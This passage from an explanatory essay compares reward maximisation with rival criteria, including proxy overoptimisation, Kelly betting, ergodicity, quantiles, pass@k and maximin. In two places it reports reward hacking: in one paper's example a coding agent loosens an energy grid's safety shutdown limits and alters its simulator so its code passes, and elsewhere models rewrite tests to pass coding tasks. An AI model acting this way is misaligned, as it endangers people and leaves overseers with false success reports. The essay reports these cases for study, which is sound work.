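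A maximiser that searches through enough options will therefore choose one that is no better than a random pick. Someone who knew about the large errors would easily beat the maximiser by choosing an option that scored about 4. The maximiser doesn't do worse than random in this example, because a large error is just as likely on a good option as on a bad one. It would do worse only if the highest scores went to worse-than-average options, as with output 3.

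It is a lot to ask that a proxy never mislead the maximiser in this way. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* found that, apart from trivial cases, such a proxy has to rank policies in the same order as the true reward, as Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) point out in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*.

### When knowing nothing is safer

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which a highly capable proxy maximiser does worse than an agent that knows nothing. They illustrate this with a humanoid robot. If an untrained neural network controls the joints, the robot will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. If a superintelligent robot maximises an arbitrary function of its camera images, it will do everything it can to produce the highest-scoring images, and the resulting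 world may look nothing like ours.

In their model, rewards depend only on outcomes, not on how the agent brings them about. The designer fixes the proxy before the agent learns about its environment. The agent then learns exactly which outcomes each policy would lead to, and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

Marklund and colleagues compare this agent with two benchmarks. The *contemporary value* is the highest true reward an agent can expect from a policy chosen without information about the environment or the true reward. The *primordial value* is the highest true reward an agent can expect if it knows the environment perfectly but maximises a reward function that contains no such information. They are interested in situations where the contemporary value is much higher, as with the robot.

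Their main theorem makes two further assumptions. The true rewards of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, so knowing one tells you nothing about the others. The set of results that the agent can bring about is also independent of the true reward. For the agent to reach a given safety threshold V, the proxy must then contain at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

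(1/p) × D(V, b), where D(V, b) = V log₂(V/b) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − b)).

Here b is the primordial value plus half the standard deviation of the reward behind it. The number p measures attainability. In each possible environment, a fully informed agent could bring about a given outcome with some maximum probability. Averaging these maximum probabilities over the environments gives one average for each outcome, and p is the largest of these averages.

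A toy case from the paper shows why so much information may be necessary. Each outcome is either safe (reward 1) or unsafe (reward 0), and each policy leads to one outcome for certain. Suppose only 1% of outcomes are safe and one outcome in a million is attainable, but 90% of policies lead to a safe outcome. An agent that picks a policy at random averages 0.9. An agent that maximises an uninformative proxy chooses among attainable outcomes independently of their safety, so it averages 0.01.

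The designer could help by listing safe outcomes and giving them the highest proxy rewards. But she doesn't know which outcomes will be attainable, and each has only a one-in-a-million chance, so she would have to list about 700,000 for an even chance that the agent can reach at least one. If it can't reach any, it goes back to choosing arbitrarily. In this toy case, the paper's bound holds with b equal to the primordial value, 0.01. The proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits to reach a true reward of 0.5.

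That is less than 300 kilobytes, which a designer could easily provide. The theorem is alarming only if safe outcomes are much rarer than 1% or each one is much harder to attain. Marklund and colleagues argue that this is realistic, using the example of a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid. They suggest that specifying a single outcome might take terabytes, and that the designer might need millions or billions of them. But the theorem is about the number of bits needed to pick out *some* safe outcome, which could be far smaller than the number needed to describe one completely.

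The independence assumption is also open to doubt. If one blackout is bad, a similar one probably is too, and people generalise in this way. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version in which outcomes fall into known groups, and all outcomes in a group have the same true reward. The bound has the same form, but p now refers to the attainability of a whole group. They argue that this may not help much, because if one outcome in a group is out of reach, similar outcomes probably are too.

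This may be the weakest step. Suppose one group contains every outcome in which the grid keeps running under its present settings, and a capable agent can nearly always bring about one of these. Then p is close to 1, and with the other toy figures unchanged, the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to about 2.3 bits. The dispute is then about whether a designer can describe such a group without leaving loopholes. In the paper's example, the designer rewards the coding agent for fewer outages and for passing simulation tests. The agent loosens the safety limits that trigger protective shutdowns and alters the simulator so that its code still passes. The designer can fix any loophole she finds, but Marklund and colleagues think there are too many to rule out in advance.

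They also prove that a limited agent can beat both the capable maximiser and the blind policy. The agent starts from the best blind policies and is penalised for moving away from them, as in reinforcement learning from human feedback. If some of those policies would in fact do better than others, then however few bits the designer can send, there is a proxy and a level of pressure that give more than the contemporary value.

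The reason is the same as in the table for the three outputs, where moderate training scored 0.862, the untrained model 0.743 and the full maximiser 0.4. Light optimisation uses the proxy only to choose among ordinary policies, where a little information is enough to help. Quantilizers, which sample from the better options under a baseline instead of taking the top one, also limit how strongly an agent optimises. Marklund and colleagues prove only that some suitable proxy exists, so a designer can't assume that hers will help, even under light optimisation.

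### How far to push

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). They replaced human judges with a fixed "gold" reward model and optimised against proxies trained on its judgments. As Aouad and colleagues summarise the result, the gold reward first grew with the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence and later declined. This divergence measures how far the optimised model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* reports similar declines in a wide range of environments and proposes an early-stopping rule that provably avoids them.

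Gao and his co-authors also varied the amount of training data, but didn't find a clear law for its effect. Aouad and colleagues propose one. In their model, the true rewards of possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and the proxy learns from M comparisons between pairs of answers. They prove that the average gain over the original model can be at most

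σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is here the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. A matching construction comes within a constant factor of this limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, moving further from the original model can't raise the limit, because the comparisons don't contain enough information.

Because of the logarithm, the maximum gain grows slowly with more data. With p = 1 and no limit on K, it is 3.77σ for 600 comparisons and 5.16σ for 300,000, so 500 times as much data raises it by only 37%.

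Aouad and colleagues tested the law using a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the gold reward and three smaller models as proxies. They generated 8,192 answers to each of 128 test prompts and used each proxy to pick the best of N answers for different values of N. They then recorded the highest average gold reward each proxy reached. For the smallest proxy, the predicted square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself.

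Plain log M explained 99.0%, so the results for the smallest proxy don't really distinguish it from the prediction. The square root fit better for the two larger proxies when the comparisons contained no noise. These results are good evidence that returns to data diminish quickly, but weaker evidence for the exact formula. The gold judge is also a model, and nobody has shown that human judgments follow the same curve.

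The researchers located each peak by checking the gold reward, which a designer normally doesn't have. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (Maier, Maier and David, 2025) argues that nobody can identify the breaking point in advance, and concludes that there should be a principled limit on how strongly developers optimise general-purpose AI. Aouad and colleagues' rule for choosing K is a partial answer, but it relies on their model of rewards and on p, which the designer would have to estimate. Maier and colleagues add that training introduces errors, so even a perfect proxy wouldn't give the designer exactly the system she specified.

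### Scoring the same runs in three ways

People can also disagree about the true reward when they evaluate a finished system. A coding model, for instance, may pass some tasks only by rewriting the tests that check its code. The evaluator can count those runs as failures, drop them, or count them as successes.

This choice can change which of two systems scores higher. Suppose one model completes 40 of 100 tasks honestly, cheats on 20 and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator drops the runs with cheating (40 out of 80), and 60% if cheating counts as success. A rival that never cheats and completes 50 of the 100 tasks wins under the first rule, ties under the second and loses under the third.

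Dropping the runs in which a model cheated assumes in effect that it would have succeeded on those tasks as often as on the others. If it cheats mostly when a task is too hard for it, dropping them overstates its success rate. Someone who wants working software would normally count cheating as failure, but someone who wants to know how well a model can get past a flawed test might reasonably count it as success.

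### Treating the proxy as evidence

A defender of reward maximisation can reply that all these maximisers misused the proxy. They should have treated it as evidence and maximised the expected true reward given that evidence. The manager who cuts estimates to a fifth does this, and so does someone who prefers a score of 4 to a score of 8 because she knows about the large errors.

Aouad and colleagues use a proxy of this kind to prove that their limit is nearly achievable. The proxy scores each answer at its expected true reward given the comparison data. For any policy that relies on the same data, the expected proxy reward equals the expected true reward, so maximising one also maximises the other, and no overoptimisation can occur on average.

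The evidence has to include everything the agent knows, though. Marklund and colleagues' theorem also covers proxies that equal the expected true reward given the designer's message, and their agent can still fall below the blind policy because it ignores another source of evidence, namely which policies lead to which outcomes. In the toy case, an agent with the correct prior would know that 90% of policies lead to safe outcomes. It could get 0.9 by picking a policy blindly, so it would never choose one with a lower expected true reward. Marklund and colleagues mention learning the designer's wishes from the environment as a possible remedy.

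If the agent has a correct prior and uses all the available evidence, the basic result holds again, so no available policy has a higher expected true reward than its own. The agent is still a maximiser, but it now maximises expected true reward, the criterion on which its rivals did better before.

The weak point is the prior. Suppose a designer knows that output 1 is worth 0.9. She thinks output 3 is probably worth 0.95, but allows a 5% chance that its high proxy score comes from a flaw in the proxy, in which case it is worth 0.4. Her expected true reward for output 3 is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.4, or about 0.92, so it is the best choice given her beliefs, and she chooses it. But the flaw is real, so she gets 0.4 and the untrained model beats her with 0.74.

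Feedback can correct this mistake. After a single unacceptable answer, her probability of a flaw rises from 5% to 39%, and she switches to output 1. But if she had initially given the flaw no probability, no number of unacceptable answers would have changed her mind. Learning from feedback also assumes that the first failure is tolerable, and on an energy grid it might be the blackout.

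## How uncertain outcomes are summarised: mean, median or chance of winning

A rival can beat a maximiser that has the true reward and the correct probabilities if the two are judged mainly on something other than average reward, such as the typical outcome, the bad outcomes, or how often one finishes ahead of the other. These criteria can give very different results when gains compound.

### A bet repeated a hundred times

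A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets on 100 tosses of a fair coin. On each toss she stakes a fraction of her current wealth. Heads adds 50% to the stake, and tails takes away 40%. Her reward is her final wealth.

If she stakes everything, each round multiplies her wealth by 1.5 or 0.6. These average 1.05, so her expected final wealth is 1.05^100 = 131.5. A smaller stake lowers the average, so no policy without borrowing has a higher mean. A reward maximiser therefore stakes everything in every round.

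The median run has 50 heads and 50 tails. Each pair of one head and one tail multiplies her wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. After 50 such pairs she has 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, of her starting wealth, even though each bet had a positive expected return.

If she stakes a quarter of her wealth, the two factors are 1.125 and 0.9. The mean is then 1.0125^100 = 3.46 and the median is 1.0125^50 = 1.86.

| Stake | Mean | Median | Worst outcome | Chance of ending above 1 | Chance of reaching 100 |
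|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 131.5 | 0.005 | almost 0 | 13.6% | 1.8% |
| A quarter | 3.46 | 1.86 | 0.00003 | 69.1% | 0.02% |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0% | 0% |

Staking everything has the highest mean, staking a quarter has the highest median, and not betting has the best worst case. If these are the only three policies, someone who needs 100 to pay off a debt should stake everything.

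About 98% of the mean of 131.5 comes from the luckiest 1% or so of runs, those with 62 or more heads. *Analyzing Sequential Betting with a Kelly-Inspired Convective-Diffusion Equation* finds the same pattern for favourable bets in general, where betting everything maximises the mean because a few extremely lucrative outcomes pull it up.

A quarter is the fixed fraction with the highest median. If the gambler stakes a fraction f, one head and one tail together multiply her wealth by

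(1 + 0.5f)(1 − 0.4f) = 1 + 0.1f − 0.2f².

The slope of this expression is 0.1 − 0.4f, which is zero at f = 0.25. At f = 0.5 the product is back to 1, so the median run breaks even, and with any larger stake it loses money.

Suppose two gamblers face the same 100 coin tosses, and she stakes a quarter of her wealth on each toss while he stakes all of his. Each head multiplies the ratio of her wealth to his by 1.125/1.5 = 0.75, and each tail multiplies it by 0.9/0.6 = 1.5. She finishes ahead if there are 58 heads or fewer, which happens in about 95.6% of runs.

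His mean wealth is 38 times hers. But if we divide her final wealth by his in each run and then average the ratios, we get about 130,000. Both figures are correct, so someone could cite the first to claim that he did far better, or the second to claim that she did.

### What Kelly and Breiman proved

The rule that picks the quarter is the *Kelly criterion*. *A New Interpretation of Information Rate* (Kelly, 1956) describes a gambler whose private wire reports the results of baseball games while he can still bet on them at even odds. The wire is noisy, so each report is correct with probability q and wrong with probability p = 1 − q.

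Staking everything on each report maximises his expected capital, which after N bets is (2q)^N times what he started with. But a single wrong report ruins him, and if he plays forever, one is certain to come. If he instead stakes a fraction ℓ of his capital each time, his long-run growth rate is

q log(1 + ℓ) + p log(1 − ℓ),

which is highest at ℓ = q − p. If the wire is right 60% of the time, he should stake a fifth of his capital, which then grows by about 2% per bet. Kelly was interested in this result because the highest growth rate, with logarithms to base 2, equals the rate at which the wire transmits information.

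A gambler who always bets the fraction that maximises the expected logarithm of their wealth will, with probability one, eventually get ahead of someone who bets any other fixed fraction, and stay ahead. In 1961, Breiman showed that maximising the expected logarithm of wealth is optimal in the long run both for reaching a given fortune in as few plays as possible and for having a large fortune after a given number of plays.

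Kelly stressed that his rule had nothing to do with how the gambler values money. He used the logarithm because it turns repeated multiplication into addition, and the law of large numbers applies to sums. If the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings, he should maximise his expected winnings. With probability one, he would then get ahead of anyone who divided the dollar differently.

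The same is true of our coin. Suppose the gambler stakes one new dollar from outside the game in each round and sets the result aside. After 100 rounds, her mean and median gains are both 5 dollars. In 86% of runs, she also finishes ahead of someone who stakes 25 cents a round. The conflict between mean and median came from compounding, so a critic of expected reward can't assume it will appear when rewards add up.

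Kelly pointed out that he had compared his gambler only with others who staked fixed fractions. This restriction matters over 100 rounds. A gambler who stakes a quarter of her wealth each round until she has 2.5, and then stops, reaches 2.5 in more than half of runs. Her median final wealth is therefore at least 2.5, compared with 1.86 for staking a quarter throughout.

A strategy that does better in the long run can also need many rounds to get ahead, as *On the Extensive Number of Plays to Achieve Superior Performance* argues for risky investments. In our bet, a gambler who stakes a quarter needs nearly 900 rounds for a 95% chance of being ahead of someone who never bets, and about 3,500 for the same chance of being ahead of someone who stakes an eighth.

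### Samuelson's objection

The economist Paul Samuelson thought people concluded too much from these theorems. His *The "Fallacy" of Maximizing the Geometric Mean in Long Sequences* (1971) attacked the belief that the Kelly rule comes close to maximising expected utility over a long sequence, where *utility* is a number for how much someone values a given final wealth. According to Ross (1999), Samuelson's point was that convergence in probability is too weak to show that any other choice is irrational.

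Increasing the number of rounds from 100 to 1,000 shows what he meant. In all but about one run in 20 million, the gambler who stakes a quarter now finishes ahead of the one who stakes everything. Yet the mean wealth from staking everything is about 6 quadrillion times the mean from staking a quarter, up from 38 times, because the size of the wins grows faster than their probability shrinks. Someone whose utility is simply wealth should therefore still stake everything.

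Cautious people have a reason to stake less than the full Kelly amount. For someone whose utility from wealth w is −1/w, the best stake in our bet is about an eighth of their wealth, whether there are ten rounds or ten thousand. This is roughly *half Kelly*, which many investors use as a safer version of the rule. It lowers the median from 1.86 to 1.59 but raises the chance of ending above 1 from 69% to 82%.

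Samuelson didn't dispute the theorems. In a later article, *Why We Should Not Make Mean Log of Wealth Big*, he granted that someone who follows the Kelly rule will beat him with a probability that approaches one. But he was acting on his own tastes for risk, so losing that contest gave him no reason to change his strategy.

Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections*, defends the Kelly rule but concedes that the objections are theoretically correct. He describes a simulation of 700 bets, each with a 14% advantage, that started with 1,000 dollars and was repeated 1,000 times. Median final wealth was 17,269 dollars with full Kelly and 8,043 dollars with half Kelly. But full Kelly ended with only 18 dollars in its worst run, and it ended with 1,000 dollars or less in 130 runs, compared with 46 for half Kelly.

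Ziemba also cites Harry Markowitz, who thinks we can fairly say that one portfolio does better than another in the long run if it is certain to overtake the other at some point and stay ahead forever. Markowitz adds that this needn't be a reason for an investor with a finite life and bills to pay to choose it. Kelly had similarly conceded that if the game ends after N bets, the right stake depends on how the gambler values being broke and being rich.

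### The ergodicity dispute

In *The Ergodicity Problem in Economics*, Peters (2019) uses the same bet, with everything staked, to argue that economics has a foundational mistake. A quantity is *ergodic* if its average over time in one long run equals its expected value, which is an average across all possible runs. Wealth in this bet isn't ergodic, because its expected value grows by 5% per round while in a typical run it shrinks by about 5%.

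Peters objects that the expected value averages over copies of the gambler whose winnings she can't share. It would describe her prospects only if she could pool her money with many others. If three gamblers with separate coins stake everything and divide the total equally after each round, their long-run growth rate rises from about −5% to +1.6% per round. Maximising the mean therefore makes more sense for a large group that shares its results than for a person with one account.

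Peters proposes that an individual should maximise the growth rate that fits the way her wealth changes. When gains compound, this is the average change in the logarithm of wealth, and when they add up, it is the average change in wealth. He acknowledges that these are the same formulas as expected utility with a logarithmic or a linear utility function. But in expected utility theory the function expresses a person's attitude to risk, whereas for Peters it depends on her circumstances, so two people who seem to differ in courage may just be in different situations.

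A group in Copenhagen tested whether people adapt in this way. Each participant twice received about 150 dollars and made 312 choices between gambles, once with fixed amounts at stake and once with fixed proportions of wealth, so that gains compounded. The researchers estimated each person's aversion to risk on a scale where 0 means linear utility and 1 means logarithmic utility. All participants shifted towards 1 when gains compounded. The published version, *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans*, reports that their choices were close to linear utility with fixed amounts and close to logarithmic utility with fixed proportions.

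Doctor, Wakker and Wang (2020), in *Economists' views on the ergodicity problem*, reply that expected utility theory makes no assumption about time. It weights each possible outcome by its probability, so it can apply to a decision that one person makes only once. Nobody has to receive the average, and any decision under uncertainty normally involves imagining outcomes that never happen.

They also give an example in which the growth rate is a very poor guide. Someone with 10,000 dollars must choose between two processes, each lasting three rounds. Each round, process A divides her wealth by 1,000, while process B multiplies it by 10 with probability 0.9999 and by 10^−200,000 otherwise. Measured in powers of ten, the average growth rate is −3 per round for A and about −19 for B, so A is better by Peters's criterion. But almost everyone would choose B, because it gives her 10 million dollars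 with a probability of 99.97%, while A leaves her with a thousandth of a cent.

The example works because three rounds are far too few for the average growth rate to indicate who is likely to be ahead. B is more likely than A to be ahead until about 6,900 rounds, when a disaster becomes more likely than not. Someone who faced many thousands of rounds would have to consider the growth rate, but most of us don't leave all our money untouched that long. Doctor and colleagues make the related point that people spend money throughout their lives, so the growth of a single sum can't capture what they want.

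They also have doubts about the experiment. The researchers paid out only ten randomly chosen rounds per setting and adjusted any sequence that would have ended below zero or above about $560, so participants' gains didn't fully compound. Compounding gambles are also harder to evaluate, which could itself make people more cautious about them.

The growth rate describes what almost certainly happens to one account that compounds for long enough, while expected utility describes how much a person values the range of outcomes she faces on the date that matters to her. Peters is right that expected wealth can describe very poorly what one gambler will experience. But his claim that expected utility theory assumes ergodicity is mistaken, because the theory doesn't involve averages over time. Even if we accept the experiment's results, they show how people choose, not how they ought to choose.

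### Quantiles and the worst tail

The median belongs to a family of criteria called *quantiles*. A policy's λ-quantile is the lowest value x for which the reward is at most x with probability at least λ. The median is the 0.5-quantile. The 0.1-quantile describes a fairly unlucky outcome and the 0.9-quantile a fairly lucky one.

In our bet, more heads always means more money, so each quantile corresponds to a run with a certain number of heads. If there are H heads in 100 rounds, the best fixed stake is 4.5 × H/100 − 2, or zero if that is negative.

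| Quantile | Heads | Best fixed stake |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 44 | nothing |
| 0.5 | 50 | 25% |
| 0.9 | 56 | 52% |
| 0.99 | 62 | 79% |

Choosing a quantile therefore means choosing how much risk to take. Manski and Tetenov (2014), in *The Quantile Performance of Statistical Treatment Rules*, explain how maximising a quantile differs from maximising expected utility. A quantile ranking depends only on the order of the outcomes, so it stays the same if we replace wealth with its square or its logarithm. This helps when we know which outcomes are better but not by how much. A quantile also exists for every distribution, while a mean may not if extreme outcomes are common enough. Manski and Tetenov mention that Rostek derived quantile maximisation from a set of axioms in 2010, so, like expected utility, it has an axiomatic foundation.

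Manski and Tetenov apply this to a health planner who uses trial data to choose between an established treatment and a new one. Suppose the better treatment is worth 10 and the worse one 0, and the planner judges procedures by their 0.2-quantile. A procedure that picks the worse treatment 1% of the time has a quantile of 10, and so does one that picks it 19% of the time. At 20%, the quantile drops to 0. The means of the three procedures are 9.9, 8.1 and 8, respectively. The planner would therefore rate the first two procedures equally, although the second makes 19 times as many mistakes, and would rate the third far below the second, although their means differ by only 0.1.

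Quantiles also don't measure how bad the outcomes beyond the chosen point are. *Conditional value at risk* includes them by averaging the reward over the worst outcomes, such as the bottom 5%. In our bet, the gambler who stakes a quarter averages 0.29 over the worst 10% of runs, while the one who never bets averages 1.

This can reverse a quantile ranking. Suppose a lender can put all her money into one loan, which has a 96% chance of returning 100 and otherwise returns nothing, or split it between two independent loans of the same kind.

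| Policy | Mean | 0.05-quantile | Average of the worst 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| One loan | 96 | 100 | 20 |
| Two half-sized loans | 96 | 50 | 48.4 |

The single loan fails only 4% of the time, so its 0.05-quantile is the same as if it never failed. With two loans, the chance that at least one fails is 7.8%, which is above 5% and so lowers the quantile. Most lenders would think it safer to split the money, and it is also safer as measured by conditional value at risk.

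The drawback is that the result depends on rare events, which are hard to estimate. In 10,000 trials, the worst 0.1% is ten observations. Someone also has to decide what share of outcomes to average, starting from the worst. Averaging all of them gives the mean, and as the share shrinks towards zero, the criterion approaches the worst possible outcome.

Manski has argued that a decision maker may reasonably maximise any summary that respects *stochastic dominance*. One policy stochastically dominates another if, for every level of reward, it is at least as likely to exceed that level, and for some level more likely. A summary respects dominance if it never ranks a dominated policy above the one that dominates it. The mean, the quantiles and conditional value at risk all respect dominance, but they can rank two policies differently when neither dominates the other.

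### Winning most of the time

If a policy counts as better than its rival when it usually gets more reward, there may be no best policy among three or more. The standard illustration is a set of four dice designed by the statistician Bradley Efron. Two players each choose a die, and the higher roll wins.

| Die | Faces | Mean | Beats two times in three | Chance of the highest roll if all four are rolled |
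|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 0, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 2.67 | B | 2/9 |
| B | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | C | 1/9 |
| C | 2, 2, 2, 2, 6, 6 | 3.33 | D | 3/9 |
| D | 1, 1, 1, 5, 5, 5 | 3 | A | 3/9 |

Die B beats C whenever C rolls a 2, which happens two-thirds of the time. C beats D if C rolls a 6 (a one-third chance) or if C rolls a 2 and D rolls a 1 (also a one-third chance), so it wins two-thirds of the time. The pattern continues in a cycle, so every die loses to another die two-thirds of the time.

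A player who maximises the expected roll chooses C. A rival with B beats the maximiser in most games, but loses most games to a player with A. B also has the lowest chance of coming first when all four dice are rolled together. Whether a player wins most often therefore depends on who else is competing, and on whether they compete in pairs or all at once.

Our bet has no such circle among fixed stakes, because staking a quarter finishes ahead of any other fixed stake in at least 54% of runs. But a gambler who can vary her stake can beat the fixed quarter in more than half of runs. Suppose she stakes a quarter for 98 rounds and 26% in round 99. If that round comes up heads, she is slightly ahead, and she protects her lead by staking a quarter in the last round. If it comes up tails, she stakes 27% in the last round, and heads then puts her ahead.

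She beats the Kelly gambler in 75% of runs, but only by about 0.4%, and finishes about 1.3% behind in the rest. If she started the same trick ten rounds before the end and raised her stake after each tail, she could win more than 99.9% of the time, but she would finish further behind in the remaining runs.

There is a limit to how much anyone can gain over the Kelly gambler in this way. Whatever fraction f a rival stakes, her wealth relative to the Kelly gambler's changes in each round by an average factor of

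½ × [(1 + 0.5f)/1.125 + (1 − 0.4f)/0.9] = 1.

The ratio of a rival's final wealth to the Kelly gambler's has an expected value of exactly 1, even if the rival varies her stake. Therefore, no rival can have a better than even chance of finishing with twice as much as the Kelly gambler. This holds for any number of rounds, which makes it more useful than a result that holds only over infinitely many. But it concerns ratios, so it isn't useful to someone who cares about the mean in dollars.

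### One attempt or many

Researchers who evaluate language models face a similar choice. They can measure the average accuracy of a single answer (*pass@1*), or how often at least one of the model's k answers to a problem is correct (*pass@k*).

Suppose a test has two problems. One model always solves the first and never the second, so it scores 0.5 however many attempts it gets. Another solves each problem 30% of the time. It scores 0.3 with one attempt, 1 − 0.7² = 0.51 with two, and 1 − 0.7^10 ≈ 0.97 with ten. The first model is better with one attempt, and the second is better with two or more.

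Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this pattern in real models. They compared *base models*, which had no reinforcement learning, with versions trained on a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The expected value of this reward is pass@1. They tested open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on mathematics, and also ran tests on programming and questions about images.

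The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In a separate experiment, training raised pass@1, the success rate with one attempt, from 26.1% to 42.5% on the training problems, but lowered pass@256.

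The trained models solved some problems more reliably, but there were also more that they never solved. The base model could solve almost all the AIME 2024 competition problems that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that training mostly made the model better at finding solutions it could already produce.

A model given hundreds of attempts might sometimes guess the right number, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The pattern also appeared in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

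Another possibility is that the trained model gives less varied answers. When the researchers increased the randomness of its output to match the base model's, its pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the base model's. Sampling 32 instead of 8 answers per problem during training also helped a little. Training on solutions from a stronger model raised the whole pass@k curve above the base model's.

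These results are for models and training methods from early 2025, and Yue and colleagues left open whether more training could eventually overtake the base model. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning can take a model beyond its base if the training problems follow a planned sequence, or curriculum. If so, the narrowing comes from particular training methods and not from reward maximisation.

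A model that solved every problem on every attempt would have the highest possible pass@k for every k, so pass@1 and pass@k can conflict only when the model can't achieve this. The limit may come from its training or from what it knows. Suppose a question is ambiguous, and the intended answer is X with a probability of 60% and Y with a probability of 40%. A model that maximises pass@1 always answers X and scores 0.6 however many attempts it gets. A model that picks X or Y with equal probability on each attempt scores 0.5 with one attempt and 0.75 with two.

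Developers can train directly for a high pass@k by giving a group of k answers a reward of 1 if any of them is correct. If the model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k on that problem is 1 − (1 − p)^k, so a small increase in p raises the score by k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. With k = 10, this multiplier is about 9 for a problem the model solves 1% of the time, 0.4 at 30%, and practically zero at 90%. Training for pass@1 gives all three a multiplier of 1. Training for pass@10 therefore rewards improvement much more on problems the model can barely solve, and hardly at all on those it usually gets right.

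The right score depends on how the answers will be used. A programmer with a good set of tests can generate 100 programs and keep one that passes, so pass@100 measures roughly what she cares about, apart from the cost of running the model 100 times. A student who asks for a proof and can't check it gets little benefit from one correct proof mixed in with 99 wrong ones. Yue and colleagues used pass@k to find the limits of what a model can solve, not to measure its practical usefulness.

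## Which environments count: one model, an average or the worst case

Most decision makers, unlike a gambler with a fair coin, have to guess the odds, and may have several models of their *environment*, the process that turns actions into rewards. They can judge a policy by its performance in the model they believe, its average performance over all the models, or its performance in the model where it does worst. Which policy is best can depend on this choice, even if everyone measures performance within each model by average reward.

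### Three acts and two states

Suppose the world is in one of two states. A decision maker gives the first state a probability of 0.8 and has to choose between three acts.

| Act | Reward in first state | Reward in second state | Expected reward | Worst case | Regret in first state | Regret in second state | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
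| C | 7 | 3 | 6.2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |

A reward maximiser chooses A. *Maximin* selects B, the act with the highest worst-case reward, because B always gives 4. An act's *regret* in a state is the gap between its reward and the highest reward that any act gives in that state. *Minimax regret* selects C, the act with the smallest maximum regret, because C's regret is never more than 3.

*The ecological rationality of decision criteria* (Galeazzi and Galeazzi, 2020) traces maximin to work by Abraham Wald in 1939 and 1945 and by von Neumann and Morgenstern in 1944. It credits Leonard Savage with proposing minimax regret in 1951.

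One act *dominates* another if it does at least as well in every state and better in at least one. None of A, B and C dominates another, but B and C would both dominate an act that gave a reward of 3 in every state. A rival that dominated the maximiser's choice would have a strong claim to be better, whatever the odds. But no act can dominate the choice of a maximiser who gives every state a non-zero probability, because that act would have a higher expected reward and she would have chosen it.

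Adding an act that none of the three rules selects can change which act minimax regret selects. Suppose a fourth act gives a reward of 0 in the first state and 10 in the second. Its expected reward is 2, its worst case is 0 and its largest regret is 10, so none of the rules selects it. But it raises the best available reward in the second state from 4 to 10. The largest regrets are then 10 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C, so minimax regret selects B instead of C.

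In 1989, Gilboa and Schmeidler gave axioms for a milder form of maximin, which uses a set of probabilities. Suppose the decision maker thinks the probability of the first state is between 0.3 and 0.8. A's expected reward is then at least 3, B's is 4, and C's is at least 4.2, so she chooses C. If she narrows the range to between 0.6 and 0.8, she chooses A, whose expected reward is now at least 6. The rule is ordinary maximin when the range is 0 to 1, and expected reward maximisation when it is a single probability.

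### When the cautious act maximises expected reward

If the first state has probability p, the expected reward is 10p for A, 4 for B and 3 + 4p for C. B is best when p is at most 0.25, C when p is between 0.25 and 0.5, and A when p is at least 0.5. Someone who chooses B because of maximin makes the same choice as a reward maximiser with a pessimistic prior.

A prior of this kind is *least favourable*, meaning it makes the best achievable expected reward as low as possible. If p is at most 0.25, no policy has an expected reward above 4, but at any higher p some policy does. B also guarantees 4. Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that the best expected reward under a least favourable prior equals the highest expected reward a policy can guarantee, if there are finitely many acts and states and the decision maker can randomise. Every maximin policy then maximises expected reward under some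 prior.

The theorem fails if the chooser can't randomise. Suppose one act yields 10 in the first state and 0 in the second, another yields 0 in the first and 10 in the second, and a third yields 4 in both. A maximin chooser who can't randomise takes the third, although it isn't the best act under any prior, because one of the other two always has an expected reward of at least 5. If she can toss a coin between those two, she expects 5 in either state and prefers that to a certain 4. The coin toss also maximises expected reward when p is 0.5.

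Randomising can also reduce the largest expected regret. In the original problem, taking A a third of the time and C two-thirds of the time gives an expected regret of 2 in both states, while C alone has a largest regret of 3. This mixture maximises expected reward when p is 0.5, because A and C then both have an expected reward of 5.

Maximin is a rival to reward maximisation, not a version of it with a pessimistic prior, because the prior needed to match maximin's choices changes from one problem to the next. If a second problem has the same two states but swaps the rewards, the acts pay 0 or 10, 4 or 4, and 3 or 7, and maximin again chooses the act that always pays 4. A reward maximiser would choose that act only if p were at least 0.75, but would choose B in the first problem only if p were at most 0.25.

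The maximin chooser collects 8 in total. If she had taken the 10-or-0 act in the first problem and the 0-or-10 act in the second, she would have collected 10 in either state, so her pair of choices is dominated. She can avoid this by using maximin to choose a single policy for both problems, which guarantees her 10. A maximiser who gives both states some probability avoids dominated pairs even if she treats the problems separately.

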